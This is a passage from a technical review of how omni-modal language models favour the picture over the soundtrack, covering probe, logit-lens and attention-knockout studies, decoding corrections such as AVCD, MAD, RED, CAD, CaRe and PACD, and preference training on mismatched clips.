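Selvakumar and colleagues conclude that the models encode the sound but fail to put it into words. On a swapped clip, the picture can't have supplied the right answer, so a decoded "drill" very probably came from the audio. They also report clips whose captions left out a sound that the decoded words included.

The size of the gap is less certain, because the two columns measure different things. The score for decoded words is a recall, so wrong words don't lower it, but a caption's score falls when the model invents a sound. A ten-second clip also has about 250 audio tokens, and each produces a top word in every layer, so the judge has hundreds of words in which to find an engine, while a caption gives it perhaps three or four chances. Scoring each clip's decoded words against another clip's reference captions would show how often matches occur by chance.

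A word decoded at one audio position also doesn't determine which sound the model will identify in the clip. Some of the 250 tokens might decode to "drill" and others to "engine" or "rain", and the model would still have to select one. Part of the failure may occur in that selection.

### Blocking the sound or the picture

For the knockouts, Selvakumar and colleagues blocked attention from the generated words to either the audio tokens or the picture tokens, in a window of nine consecutive layers that they moved through the model. They asked about one stream at a time, with "describe what you see" or "describe what you hear". The changes below are approximate.

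| Clip and request | Audio blocked | Picture blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Intact, describe the picture | No significant change | Falls by 10% |
| Intact, describe the sound | Falls by 10% | Falls by 10% |
| Swapped, describe the picture | No change | Falls by 40% in the final layers |
| Swapped, describe the sound | Falls by up to 50% in the final layers | Rises by 50% in the final layers |

On intact clips, blocking the audio in a window of nine layers barely affected the model's descriptions of the sound. On its own, this result might only mean that the sound got through in the other layers. But the same block harmed the descriptions far more on swapped clips, where the picture couldn't make up for the blocked audio. The comparison supports the researchers' interpretation that the model infers much of the sound from the picture when the two agree.

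The most important result is in the bottom right cell, where the model described the sound better without access to the picture in the final layers. Blocking a mismatched soundtrack never improved a description of the picture. The interference that Selvakumar and colleagues measured therefore ran only from the picture to the description of the sound.

VideoLLaMA 2.1 showed the same effect strongly. In MiniCPM-o 2.6, the improvement on swapped clips was smaller, and blocking the picture also improved descriptions of the sound on intact clips, where the picture ought to have helped. Selvakumar and colleagues suspect that MiniCPM moves information across more layers than their nine-layer window covers.

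### What the knockouts secure

The knockouts show that in these models, direct attention late in the network from the words being generated to the picture lowers the score for describing a mismatched soundtrack. Damage from the intervention is unlikely to explain this, because cutting connections in a working network usually makes the output worse, and here it made the output better. The falls in the table are weaker evidence, because some of each fall could come from putting the model into a state it never encountered in training.

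The improvement doesn't prove that the model recovered the sound. The judge deducts marks for invented sounds, so the score would rise if the model stopped reporting a helicopter, even if it didn't add the crying baby. Separate counts of sounds correctly named and sounds invented would show how much each contributed. Some of the gain is probably recovery, because a model that only stopped inventing sounds would have little left to write, and an almost empty description should score poorly.

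The amount recovered is also unclear. Selvakumar and colleagues write that blocking the picture recovers about 50% "relative performance" and brings the score close to the level for intact clips. From a starting point of 23%, a relative rise of 50% gives

$$23 \times 1.5 = 34.5\%,$$

which is far from the 60% for intact clips. If they mean half of the lost ground, the result is 41.5%, which is still well short. The knockouts used a different prompt from the one that produced the 23%, so the starting score may have been higher, but the sentence can't be squared with the paper's headline figures as they stand.

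Selvakumar and colleagues also write that the deeper layers actively suppress the audio, but the knockouts show only that the picture interferes. Suppression would mean that something in the network weakens the audio signal. Simple competition would produce the same table, because the model has to choose one next word, and the picture may just raise the score of "helicopter" more than the audio raises the score of "baby".

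Blocking the picture also changes the other weights, because they must still add up to 100%. If the picture held a share $A_V$ of a token's attention, every remaining weight becomes

$$\alpha'_{tj} = \frac{\alpha_{tj}}{1 - A_V}.$$

With $A_V$ = 30%, each of the other shares grows by a factor of 1.43. An audio share of 1% would rise only to 1.4%, so this amplification probably isn't the main cause of the improvement. Still, the experiment removes the picture and amplifies the audio at the same time.

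The knockout leaves two routes by which information from the picture can reach the generated words. The prompt tokens can carry it, and the generated words attend to the prompt more than to anything else. The audio tokens can carry it too, because Qwen2.5-Omni places the picture tokens of each two-second chunk before the sound tokens. A description that remains wrong after the knockout may therefore still reflect the picture. Blocking attention from the prompt and audio tokens to the picture would test these routes.

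### Decoding a mismatch between the question and the clip

Nguyen and colleagues measured a different conflict, between a clip and a question with a false detail, and most open models almost never objected to the detail. To find out whether the mismatch was nevertheless present inside the model, they trained a probe for each of eight open models. A probe is a small classifier that receives a hidden state and predicts a label, in this case whether the question was standard or misleading:

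$$P(\text{misleading} \mid h_l) = \sigma(w_l \cdot h_l + b_l),$$

where $h_l$ is the vector at the last input token in layer $l$, $w_l$ and $b_l$ are learned weights, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. They kept all four questions about a clip in the same fold, so the probe never had to classify a question about a clip from its training data.

The wording alone can reveal that a question is misleading, so Nguyen and colleagues repeated the test after removing the part of the hidden states that was predictable from a numerical summary of the question's text. The table gives the probes' percentage accuracy before and after this removal.

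| Model | False detail about the picture | False detail about the sound |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 86.0 → 77.7 | 75.6 → 67.0 |
| OmniVinci | 84.4 → 78.9 | 78.8 → 66.1 |
| Uni-MoE-2.0-Omni | 84.4 → 76.7 | 76.3 → 65.6 |
| OLA | 84.0 → 79.0 | 77.8 → 67.7 |
| Video-SALMONN 2 | 83.5 → 80.7 | 77.1 → 65.8 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 83.2 → 78.7 | 78.6 → 69.5 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 76.5 → 79.8 | 64.9 → 65.0 |
| Baichuan-Omni 1.5 | 99.3 → 99.8 | 98.7 → 100.0 |
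| Classifier that uses only the question's words | 73.4 | 71.4 |

For false details about the picture, every model still scored above the word-only classifier after the removal, by 3 to 7 points excluding Baichuan. This is modest but consistent evidence that the models' hidden states reflect a comparison of the question with the video.

The evidence for sound is much weaker. After the removal, seven of the eight models fell below the word-only classifier, scoring between 65.0% and 69.5%. Each probe had two standard questions for every misleading one, so if these figures are plain accuracy, a probe that always answered "standard" would score 66.7%. Nguyen and colleagues give the chance level as 50%, which would be right only if the score weighted the two classes equally. They acknowledge that the evidence for sound is weaker and that words explain part of it.

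In six of the models the signal was clearest in layers 14 to 17, about the middle of the network in OLA, and in Qwen3-Omni it was clearest in layer 30 of 48. In Baichuan-Omni, however, the probe was already almost perfect at layer 2. It seems unlikely that a model could have compared a question with several minutes of film so early, so the probe may have picked up some other difference between the two sets of inputs. Nguyen and colleagues leave Baichuan out of their comparison of picture and sound because its signal is near the ceiling.

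### Readable is not the same as usable

A probe can succeed by finding any pattern that separates the two kinds of question, even if later layers don't use that pattern. Baichuan is the clearest example. When Nguyen and colleagues used a probe's output to raise the scores of the options for objecting to the question, all eight models improved, but Baichuan improved least, although its signal was by far the easiest to read. The gains in the other seven show that the signal is good enough to base a better answer on, but not that the unmodified models had any means of using it.

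The logit lens would be better evidence that the model can use the information, because it relies on the model's own output matrix instead of a trained classifier. Nguyen and colleagues used it to measure how much probability each layer gives the correct answer letter. They say that in five models, including Qwen2.5-Omni and OLA, the right answer is readable in the middle layers and then lost. Their figures give this weak support for misleading questions. Qwen2.5-Omni's highest average probability in any layer was 0.69 for standard questions about the picture, 0.12 for misleading questions about the picture and 0.02 for misleading questions about the sound. These values are close to the model's accuracy on each kind of question, so there is little sign that a correct objection was the leading answer in the middle layers and then disappeared.

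In the other three models, the lens showed almost nothing in any layer, and Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the information is in a form that the output matrix can't decode. But on standard questions about the picture, the lens probability for OmniVinci peaked at 0.005, although the model answered 75.4% of them correctly. At the last layer the lens should reproduce the model's own output, so a peak that low is hard to explain. The model may output its answer in a form that the lens analysis didn't include, such as a letter preceded by a space. Nguyen and colleagues base their claim on the probes rather than the lens, which seems right.

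For the seven models that rarely objected, the correct objection came second in the final ranking of the six options on 23.0% of the misleading questions, compared with 15.2% of the matching standard questions and 16.7% if the order were random. A little of the signal therefore reaches the output, but in most cases the model wasn't close to objecting.

All of this evidence concerns text that contradicts a clip. In the siren scene, nothing in the question is false, and the model only has to report the sound. The probes show that a model can carry a signal that its answers don't reflect, but they don't show that it compares the audio with the video and detects that a dog is silent.

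### Asking the model what it knows

An and colleagues find a similar gap without training a probe. To establish what a model knows about a clip, they asked it to describe the clip, and a judge counted the description as a success if it included at least one key element of the reference. They compared these descriptions with the model's answers to questions from AVHBench and from OmniBench, a test of reasoning about images and sound. When the researchers added a second stream or irrelevant text, the descriptions stayed good but accuracy on the questions fell.

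They link this to how closely each input token resembles the response. For an input token with final-layer vector $h_j$ and response tokens with vectors $r_1, r_2, \ldots$, they define a score

$$s_j = \max_k \cos(h_j, r_k).$$

Text tokens scored higher than audio and picture tokens overall, although the ranges overlapped. An and colleagues then sorted the audio and picture tokens of each example into low, middle and high groups by this score, set one group's vectors to zero in every layer and had the model respond again. Zeroing the high group worsened answers to questions the most, but descriptions hardly changed whichever group was zeroed.

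The masking is an intervention, so it is good evidence that the high-scoring tokens matter for answering. The steadiness of the descriptions is less informative because finding one key element is easy. A two-second bark covers about 50 of Qwen2.5-Omni's audio tokens, so a model can lose many of them and still mention a dog.

Other results depend on how the score is calculated. The reported average rises when inputs are added, but each example's score is the highest value across the available inputs, and a maximum over more candidates tends to be higher even if nothing else changes. The score also uses the best match among the response's tokens, so a long description has more chances of a close match than a short answer.

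One result from An and colleagues bears directly on conflict between streams. They took the single highest-scoring token for each of 120 examples, pooled over four models, and used entropy to measure how evenly these tokens were divided between picture and sound. Entropy is 1 bit for an even split and 0 if all the tokens come from one stream. It was 0.82 bits for descriptions, roughly a three-to-one split, and 0.07 bits for answers to questions, which corresponds to 119 of the 120 tokens coming from the same stream. Entropy doesn't show which stream that was, but answers to questions evidently lined up with one stream far more than descriptions did.

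An and colleagues treat a written description as evidence that the model knows something, whereas Selvakumar and colleagues report knowledge that fails to appear in the written description. Both could be right, because An and colleagues didn't select their clips for extreme mismatch and required only one correct element. But their findings don't confirm that a model which leaves the siren out of its caption has registered it. Only the decoded words and the knockouts address that case.

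### Does the preference come from a vision-language model?

Many omni-modal models build on systems that developers first trained on images and text. Selvakumar and colleagues asked whether the preference for the picture comes from there. They compared Qwen2.5-Omni with Qwen2.5-VL, a model without audio that they treat as its base, in three steps:

1. Qwen2.5-Omni receives a clip with sound and responds to "Describe what you hear".
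2. At each word of that response, Qwen2.5-VL receives the same picture, the instruction and the words so far, but no sound, and ranks every possible next word.
3. The researchers note where the word that Qwen2.5-Omni chose comes in Qwen2.5-VL's ranking.

They repeated the comparison with InternOmni and InternVL. The first three rows of the table cover only the words that describe sounds. The last row covers the full responses and gives the KL divergence, which measures how much the two models' predictions differ and is zero when they are identical.

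| | Qwen2.5-Omni against Qwen2.5-VL | InternOmni against InternVL |
|---|---|---|
| Word ranked first by the model without sound | 66.1% | 70.6% |
| Ranked second or third | 19.3% | 19.3% |
| Ranked lower | 14.6% | 10.1% |
| KL divergence | 0.40 | 0.46 |

About 85% of the words that Qwen2.5-Omni used for sounds were among the top three guesses of Qwen2.5-VL, which had no audio. In the swapped clip with the helicopter, Qwen2.5-VL's first choices matched the words for the invented helicopter sound but not the words for the child's speech, which was in the soundtrack. This comparison separates words that came from the audio from words that could have come from the picture.

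The 85% figure overstates the case, however. It covers the whole set, half of which is intact clips. If a dog is barking on screen and on the soundtrack, a model that relied entirely on the audio would write "barking", and Qwen2.5-VL would predict the same word. Only the swapped clips can distinguish the two explanations, so a separate figure for them would be better evidence. Qwen2.5-VL also receives the words that Qwen2.5-Omni has already written, and after "the sound of a dog", "barking" is easy to guess without either stream.

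Even a high figure for the swapped clips would show only that Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen2.5-VL are similar, not that the similarity is inherited. An and colleagues list Qwen2.5-Omni's parts as a Qwen2.5 language model, the vision encoder of Qwen2.5-VL and the audio encoder of Whisper, a speech recogniser. On that account, the two models share a vision encoder and a text-only ancestor, but Qwen2.5-Omni's language layers did not start from Qwen2.5-VL's. Shared parts and similar training data could produce the resemblance. InternOmni is a better test of inheritance because its developers started from InternVL, and its figures are slightly higher. Comparing each model with an unrelated vision-language model would show how much of the similarity is specific to the family.

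Selvakumar and colleagues say in their abstract that they trace the imbalance to training, but their discussion is more cautious, saying that the bias could come from the starting model or from instruction data dominated by images. Chen and colleagues more than tripled Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on sound with the wrong picture by training it on mismatched clips. This supports the general idea that training matters more than architecture, but it doesn't indicate whether Qwen2.5-Omni inherited the bias or acquired it in its own training. An and colleagues leave the cause open. Their candidates are the text-centred architecture, the training data and the difficulty of aligning different kinds of input.

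The replications are also less independent than the number of models suggests. Most of the omni-modal models that An and colleagues tested have a language model from the Qwen family, including Qwen2.5-Omni, Qwen3-Omni, OmniVinci and MiniCPM-o 2.6, so all four could share a behavior that comes from the Qwen language models. Selvakumar and colleagues worked mostly on a 3-billion-parameter model and mainly examined sounds other than speech. The largest open model in the other two studies is the 30B Qwen3-Omni. On IMAVB it differed from the other open models in that it objected often and had the weakest probe signal for sound.

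## Correcting the answer as it is generated

One way to test whether a model registered a sound is to change how its scores become words, without changing its weights, and see whether the right answer appears. Selvakumar and colleagues did something similar when they blocked the picture in the final layers and got better descriptions of the sound. Such a correction adds no new information about sound to the model, so if it restores enough right answers, the evidence was probably already there, unless the correction only made the model more likely to answer "no".

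Most of these repairs use contrastive decoding, which chooses each next word by comparing the model's predictions with and without part of the input.

### Contrastive decoding on one question

The corrected score of a candidate word $w$ is

$$s(w) = (1+\alpha)\, z_{\text{full}}(w) - \alpha\, z_{\text{reduced}}(w),$$

where $z_{\text{full}}$ is the model's score with the complete input, $z_{\text{reduced}}$ is its score after part of the input has gone, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. An equivalent form, $z_{\text{full}} + \alpha(z_{\text{full}} - z_{\text{reduced}})$, is easier to interpret. It takes whatever the missing part contributed and adds it again, $\alpha$ times over.

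*MAD* (Chung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a clip in which a hammer is visible but silent. If the question is "Is the hammer making a sound?", only two answers matter, so we can follow the calculation with one number, the score for "yes" minus the score for "no". The values below are invented for illustration.

| Input to the model | "Yes" score minus "no" score | Answer |
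|---|---|---|
| Picture and sound | +0.4 | Yes |
| Picture only | +1.6 | Yes |
| Sound only | −0.8 | No |
| Question only | +0.2 | Yes |

Taking the picture-only run as the reduced input, with $\alpha = 1$, gives

$$2 \times 0.4 - 1.6 = -0.8,$$

and the answer changes to "no". Adding the sound had already moved the model from +1.6 to +0.4, which is the right direction but not far enough. If the model had ignored the sound, both runs would have scored +1.6 and the correction would have changed nothing. This is why a successful correction is informative about the cause.

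The choice of reduced input greatly affects accuracy. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD), an earlier method for images, reduces the input by adding noise to the picture. When Jung, Jang and Chung (2025) extended VCD to sound in the most direct way in *AVCD*, VideoLLaMA2's accuracy on AVHBench fell from 78.05% to 62.44%.

### AVCD: masking the less dominant inputs

Audio-Visual Contrastive Decoding (AVCD), which Jung and colleagues published in May 2025, treats the text, picture and sound as three competing inputs. It works as follows for each new word:

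1. It measures how much attention the last token gives to each input, averaged over the layers. The input with the largest share counts as dominant.
2. If the model is already confident about the next word, it accepts that word and skips the remaining steps.
3. Otherwise, it masks the most-attended tokens in the other two inputs, first in each one separately and then in both together.
4. It combines the scores from the masked runs with those from the full run.

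When the text is dominant and both streams have the same strength $\alpha$, as in Jung and colleagues' tests, their formula reduces to

$$s = (2 + 2\alpha)\, z_{AV} + z_A + z_V - 2\alpha\, z_Q.$$

Here $z_{AV}$ comes from the full run, $z_A$ from the run with the picture masked, $z_V$ from the run with the sound masked, and $z_Q$ from the run with both masked. The formula subtracts only $z_Q$. It therefore penalises answers that the model would give from the question alone, but it does not set the sound against the picture. With their AVHBench setting of $\alpha = 2.5$, the hammer example gives

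$$7 \times 0.4 - 0.8 + 1.6 - 5 \times 0.2 = 2.6,$$

which is still "yes". Real scores would differ somewhat, because AVCD masks only the most-attended tokens and leaves the rest.

The text seems to have been dominant throughout. It received about 70% of VideoLLaMA2's final-layer attention, and a version of AVCD that always treated the text as dominant scored exactly the same on AVHBench as the adaptive version. The step that finds the dominant input therefore did not improve the score on this benchmark.

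AVCD raised accuracy on AVHBench from 78.05% to 81.95% for VideoLLaMA2 and from 60.00% to 66.83% for Video-SALMONN. The paper reports a relative gain of 6% for VideoLLaMA2, but its scores give 5% (3.9 percentage points). The AVHBench accuracies in its main tables all match a whole number of correct answers out of 205, so the test probably used 205 questions, not the full 5,302. If so, VideoLLaMA2 answered eight more questions correctly with AVCD.

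### MAD: weighting the streams by the question

Modality-Adaptive Decoding (MAD), from January 2026, adds information about what the question requires. Before answering, the model receives the prompt "To answer this question, which modality is needed (audio, video, or both)?" Its scores for the words "audio", "video" and "both" become three weights, $r_A$, $r_V$ and $r_{AV}$, which add up to 1. MAD then runs the model with both streams, with each stream alone and with neither. *CAD*, a later paper that builds on MAD, collects the terms into

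$$s = (2 + 2\gamma r_{AV})\, z_{AV} + \big(1 - \gamma(r_{AV} - r_A)\big)\, z_A + \big(1 - \gamma(r_{AV} - r_V)\big)\, z_V - \gamma(r_A + r_V)\, z_Q,$$

where $\gamma$ is the overall strength, set to 2.5. If the model puts all its weight on "audio" for the hammer question, the result is

$$2 \times 0.4 + 3.5 \times (-0.8) + 1 \times 1.6 - 2.5 \times 0.2 = -0.9,$$

and the answer is "no". If it puts all its weight on "both", the same scores give +1.6 and the answer stays "yes". The correction depends on the model judging correctly which stream the question is about.

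Chung and colleagues tested this judgement on 300 questions, and the weights matched the type of question on average. On CMM, however, most of VideoLLaMA2's improvement came from combining the four runs rather than from adapting the weights. It scored 73.5% without correction, 79.4% with three equal weights and 81.3% with adaptive ones. Equal weights helped much less in the AVHBench tests in *CAD*, raising Qwen2.5-Omni (7B) from 76.1% to 78.0%, compared with 81.2% for full MAD.

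### RED: separating what each stream contributes

Relevant Evidence Decoding (RED), from October 2026, measures every contribution against the same baseline, which is the model's prediction from the question alone. For an input $S$ (the sound $A$, the picture $V$ or both), the contribution to a word $w$ is

$$\Delta^S(w) = \log p^S(w) - \log p^Q(w).$$

This is a form of pointwise mutual information, a measure of how much an observation changes the probability of an outcome. Whatever the two streams contribute together beyond their separate contributions is the joint part,

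$$\Delta^I = \Delta^{AV} - \Delta^A - \Delta^V.$$

In the hammer example, the sound contributes −0.8 − 0.2 = −1.0, the picture contributes +1.4, and both together contribute +0.2. The joint part is therefore 0.2 + 1.0 − 1.4 = −0.2.

RED then uses only the question's text to classify it as requiring the sound, the picture, both, a comparison of the two, or neither. It adds the corresponding contribution to the full prediction. For the hammer question, it adds the sound's contribution, which gives 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.6 and the answer "no". For a question about whether sound and picture match, it adds the joint part instead.

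According to *Relevant Evidence Decoding for Audio-Visual Hallucination Mitigation*, RED raised accuracy by up to 7.0 points on CMM, 6.3 on AVHBench and 3.8 on SVHalluc, the test of misleading speech. On average, RED took 1.5 times as long as the uncorrected model to produce the first word, compared with 2.6 times for MAD. RED saves time by running only the inputs that the question requires.

A swap test in the same paper gives more direct evidence about the cause. RED's developers took questions from AVHBench and replaced one stream with material from another clip. In 1,621 pairs the replacement changed the right answer, and in 1,738 it did not. Averaged over three models, the results for questions about the sound were:

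| Questions about the sound | Uncorrected | With RED |
|---|---|---|
| Sound replaced, both answers right | 28.0% | 58.3% |
| Picture replaced, answer changed although it should not | 26.3% | 9.2% |

Random guessing would get both answers right 25% of the time, so the uncorrected models barely followed the change in the sound. Since RED only recombines the model's own predictions, the improvement means the models had information about the sound that they were not using. For questions about the picture, the uncorrected models got both answers right in 60.0% of pairs, and RED raised this to 70.1%.

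With RED, the share of present things that received a "yes" rose from 78.8% to 84.7% across the models, while the share for absent things fell from 23.6% to 19.3%. Changing the uncorrected models' threshold for "yes" would have moved both shares in the same direction, so RED did more than shift the models towards "no".

Some of RED's gain may come from how the benchmarks are built. RED subtracts average scores estimated from 100 unlabelled questions in each benchmark, which pulls the answers towards an even split between "yes" and "no". That helps on CMM and AVHBench, where exactly half the correct answers are "yes", but an ordinary user's questions aren't balanced this way. On CMM, this step accounted for 1.9 points of the gain for Qwen2.5-Omni (7B) and almost nothing for the other two models.

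### CAD, CaRe and PACD: correcting when the runs disagree

If sound and picture help each other, a method that always favours one stream will discard some good answers. CAD's developers measured how often combining the streams hurt or helped Qwen2.5-Omni (7B) on 800 CMM questions. When the sound-only and picture-only runs were both right, the joint run was wrong 4.5% of the time. When both were wrong, it was right 8.7% of the time.

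CAD (Conflict-Aware Decoding) therefore checks for conflict before it corrects anything. It first computes

$$C = g \cdot \frac{D_{A,V} + D_F}{2},$$

where $D_{A,V}$ measures how much the sound-only and picture-only predictions differ, and $D_F$ measures how far the joint prediction departs from a weighted average of them. The factor $g$ is largest when both streams are equally relevant to the question. CAD then compares the answers of the three runs. It does nothing if they agree. If the joint answer follows one stream, CAD intervenes only if the other stream is more relevant to the question and more decisive. An intervention moves weight from the joint run to the single-stream runs, and otherwise CAD is identical to MAD. Because $g$ is zero when the model rates only one stream as relevant, the extra check can matter only when the model gives some weight to the other stream.

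Mi, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cross-Modal Hallucinations by Correcting Modality Misrouting in Omnimodal LLMs*, change the model's hidden state instead of its output scores. Their method, CaRe, has the model name the stream that the question needs and then answer from that stream alone. If the answer differs from the joint answer, CaRe shifts the joint run's vector $h^{AV}$ at the last input token towards the single-stream vector $h^r$:

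$$\tilde{h}^{AV} = h^{AV} + \alpha\,(h^r - h^{AV}).$$

CaRe moves the vector toward the single-stream one in the last three layers, and moves it further when the single-stream answer is confident. At $\alpha = 1$ the vector would become the single-stream one, so CaRe is a compromise between keeping the other stream and ignoring it.

Mi and colleagues justify this by counting how many of the wrong joint answers the relevant stream gets right on its own. The share was 52.9% to 74.4% on CMM and 31.9% to 46.2% on AVHBench. These are yes-or-no questions, however, so random answers would correct about half of the errors, which is more than the single stream corrected on AVHBench. To interpret the shares, we would also need to know how many of the right joint answers the single stream gets wrong. Final accuracy with CaRe is better evidence. On Qwen2.5-Omni (7B), it rose from 69.8% to 82.3% on AVHBench,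 which would not happen if the single stream made as many right answers wrong as it corrected.

These methods help little when every run gives the same wrong answer. Sun, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *PACD*, found that OmniVinci gave the same answer from the sound alone, the picture alone and both together on 1,791 of SVHalluc's 2,405 questions. That answer was wrong 806 times, and MAD corrected only 23 of these errors. Some SVHalluc questions need both streams, so agreement between single-stream runs is weak evidence that the answer to those questions is right.

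If the runs disagree, PACD (Provenance-Aware Consensus Decoding) takes the answer from the more relevant stream, unless that answer has weak support and MAD clearly favours another. If they agree, PACD calculates how much the relevant stream's tokens add to the score of each possible answer at each layer. It switches to another answer only if most of the later layers favour it and the model's overall confidence allows the switch. Sun and colleagues caution that these layer readings are not exact causal attributions.

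### The six methods compared

Gains in the table are in percentage points over the uncorrected model, as reported in each method's own paper. The delays come from tests in the RED paper.

| Method | What it contrasts | Extra cost | Models | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVCD | Full input against runs with the most-attended sound and picture tokens masked | Up to three more runs per word; 1.2 to 5.7 times the delay to the first word | VideoLLaMA2, Video-SALMONN | AVHBench 3.9 and 6.8 |
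| MAD | Both streams, each alone and neither, weighted by the question | Three more runs per word and one prompt; 2.6 times the delay on average | VideoLLaMA2, Qwen2.5-Omni (7B) | CMM 7.8 and 8.7; AVHBench 2.0 and 4.7 |
| RED | The required stream against the question alone | Usually two or three more runs, one of them text only; 1.5 times the delay on average | VideoLLaMA2.1, Qwen2.5-Omni (3B, 7B) | CMM 2.8–7.0; AVHBench 3.7–6.3; SVHalluc 2.9–3.8 |
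| CAD | MAD's four runs, plus the disagreement between them | MAD's runs and a small calculation | VideoLLaMA2, OmniVinci, Qwen2.5-Omni (3B, 7B) | CMM 4.1–14.1; AVHBench 4.5–8.0 |
| CaRe | Hidden state with both streams against hidden state with one | A text prompt, a single-stream run and, after a conflict, a corrected run | Qwen2.5-Omni (3B, 7B), MiniCPM-o 2.6 | CMM 5.6–15.4; AVHBench 4.6–12.5 |
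| PACD | Answers of the separate runs, plus each stream's contribution by layer | MAD's runs and a reading of the later layers | VideoLLaMA2, OmniVinci, Qwen2.5-Omni (3B, 7B) | CMM 5.0–18.9; AVHBench 6.5–8.0; SVHalluc 4.1–12.8 |

RED looks weaker than the other autumn methods in the CMM column because its score averages all six CMM subcategories, while CAD, CaRe and PACD use only the two about visual and audio dominance. On those two, Qwen2.5-Omni (7B) reached 87.4% with RED, 87.3% with PACD, 85.9% with CaRe and 85.0% with CAD. These scores are nearly tied, since each is based on 800 questions and has a sampling error of more than two points either way. PACD's reported 27.6% gain on CMM is relative, for a rise from 68.4% to 87.3%.

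### The same baseline in five papers

Five of the six papers report results for Qwen2.5-Omni (7B) with no correction, with AVCD and with MAD. These results should agree across papers, since the model and the questions are the same. The table gives the percentage accuracy averaged over CMM's two dominance subcategories, and the percentage accuracy on AVHBench's questions about sound.

| Tests by | CMM: uncorrected | CMM: AVCD | CMM: MAD | AVHBench sound: uncorrected | AVHBench sound: AVCD | AVHBench sound: MAD |
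|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chung and colleagues | 68.4 | 69.6 | 80.6 | 73.0 | 75.8 | 78.7 |
| *Relevant Evidence Decoding for Audio-Visual Hallucination Mitigation* | 70.5 | 71.2 | 80.1 | 73.4 | 76.4 | 78.8 |
| Mi and colleagues | 70.5 | 69.1 | 72.5 | 67.6 | 77.9 | 79.0 |
| *CAD* | 70.9 | 68.5 | 80.6 | 75.7 | 75.6 | 79.4 |
| Sun and colleagues | 68.4 | 69.4 | 80.3 | 73.0 | 68.1 | 78.9 |

MAD's scores are similar across the five papers, except that Mi and colleagues measured 72.5% on CMM where the other four papers report about 80%. CaRe's reported lead of 13.4 points over MAD is based on the lower score, and would be between five and six points against 80%. AVCD's effect on the sound questions ranges from a loss of 4.9 points to a gain of 10.3, so it is unclear whether AVCD helps this model. Even the uncorrected model's score on those questions varies by eight points, which is more than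 MAD's gain in four of the five papers.

Training-free methods can still need tuning. AVCD and MAD set their correction strengths using 100 labelled examples from each benchmark, and CAD relies on settings its developers chose by hand.

### Would it be enough to withhold a stream?

RED's developers also tried a much simpler fix on Qwen2.5-Omni (7B), giving the model only the stream that the question needs. The model then scored 81.7% on AVHBench and 88.3% on CMM, compared with 81.9% and 89.2% with RED and 76.2% and 82.2% without correction. Choosing the stream with a simple rule based on the question's wording worked as well as having the model choose, which is unsurprising because many questions end in "in the audio" or "in the video". Dropping the distracting stream therefore achieves nearly all of RED's gain on these two benchmarks. This supports the view that interference causes many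 of the errors, but it is no evidence that RED helps a model combine sight and sound.

When the developers deliberately gave extra weight to the wrong stream for the question, accuracy on AVHBench fell to 75.4%, slightly below the uncorrected model's. A method that misjudges a question could therefore suppress a stream that the answer depends on, and the risk is greatest for questions that need both streams.

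Results on such questions are mostly encouraging but limited. On Music-AVQA, which mixes questions about sound, picture and both, AVCD raised VideoLLaMA2's score from 81.3% to 81.6% and MAD raised it from 78.1% to 79.1%, each in its own paper's tests. RED raised Qwen2.5-Omni (7B) from 64.5% to 67.1%, and from 31.9% to 40.5% on the 2,508 questions that GPT-4o could not reliably answer from a single frame. On WorldSense, Chung and colleagues found that MAD raised VideoLLaMA2's score from 23.3% to 25.6%, but CAD's developers found that MAD lowered it from 25.9% to 25.0%, while CAD raised it to 28.8%. Sun and colleagues report an average relative gain of 7.7% over the best competing method on two general audio-visual benchmarks, OmniVideoBench and FutureOmni.

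Results are mixed on questions that ask models to compare the streams directly. RED improved scores on AVHBench's matching task for all three models, by 1.4 to 7.8 points. But on SVHalluc's task of judging whether the speech describes the events on screen, Qwen2.5-Omni (3B) fell from 74.5% to 65.3% with RED and to 59.2% with MAD. Both methods raised the model's average on SVHalluc despite this loss on the task that most plainly requires both streams.

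Free descriptions have been tested much less than fixed answers. Jung and colleagues scored captions, and AVCD raised VideoLLaMA2's average from 3.14 to 3.31. CAD, CaRe and PACD compare how strongly a model favors each answer in a known set, such as "yes" and "no". In the siren scene, the request "describe what you hear" doesn't come with a set of answers, so these methods would need another way to detect that the model was about to add a bark.

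## Training models on mismatched clips

Decoding corrections can only use information the model already picks up, and most require running the model extra times for each answer. Another approach is to change the model itself through training. If models rely on the picture because the sound in their training footage almost never contradicted it, training them on clips in which sound and picture disagree might teach them to stop.

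In 2024, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Video-LLaMA, a weak model from 2023 that had answered "yes" to almost everything, on their unchecked training set. Its accuracy on AVHBench's two hallucination tasks rose from about 50% to 83.9% and 77.3%. On the matching task, which requires both sound and picture, it reached only 55.6%, barely better than always giving the same answer. The model learned to stop saying "yes" to everything, but the matching result gives little evidence that it learned to compare sound with picture.

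### One preference pair for a muted clip

Most later studies use preference training, which shows a model a good and a bad answer to the same input and trains it to favour the good one. The usual method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). One pair that Wen and colleagues built for their THUD study uses an animated music video with its soundtrack muted. The preferred answer states that the track is silent throughout. The rejected answer describes female vocals, an electronic rock beat, rain, thunder, static and breaking glass.

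Let $c$ be the input (the clip and the question), $y^+$ the preferred answer and $y^-$ the rejected one. DPO keeps a frozen copy of the starting model, $p_{\text{ref}}$, and adjusts the trained model $p_\theta$ to reduce

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid c)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y^- \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid c)}\right]\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the same squeezing function as in the probes and $\beta$ sets how strongly the frozen copy holds the model back. All three preference methods below use $\beta = 0.1$. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.69$. Suppose that training raises the log-probability of "the track is silent" by 5 and lowers that of the rock-beat answer by 10. The bracket becomes 15, and the loss falls to $-\log \sigma(1.5) = 0.20$.

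This loss doesn't depend on why the probabilities changed, so a model could reduce it either by checking the audio or by becoming more likely to call any clip silent. Which of these it learns depends on the other pairs in the training set.

### Three ways to build the pairs

| Method | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| OmniDPO (September 2025) | An answer written with a description of the sound; the same answer with clean input | An answer written without that description; the same answer with noise added to the picture or sound |
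| Audio-contrastive preference optimisation (April 2026) | A description of the substituted sound; a caption with its own soundtrack | A description of the picture; the same caption with another clip's soundtrack |
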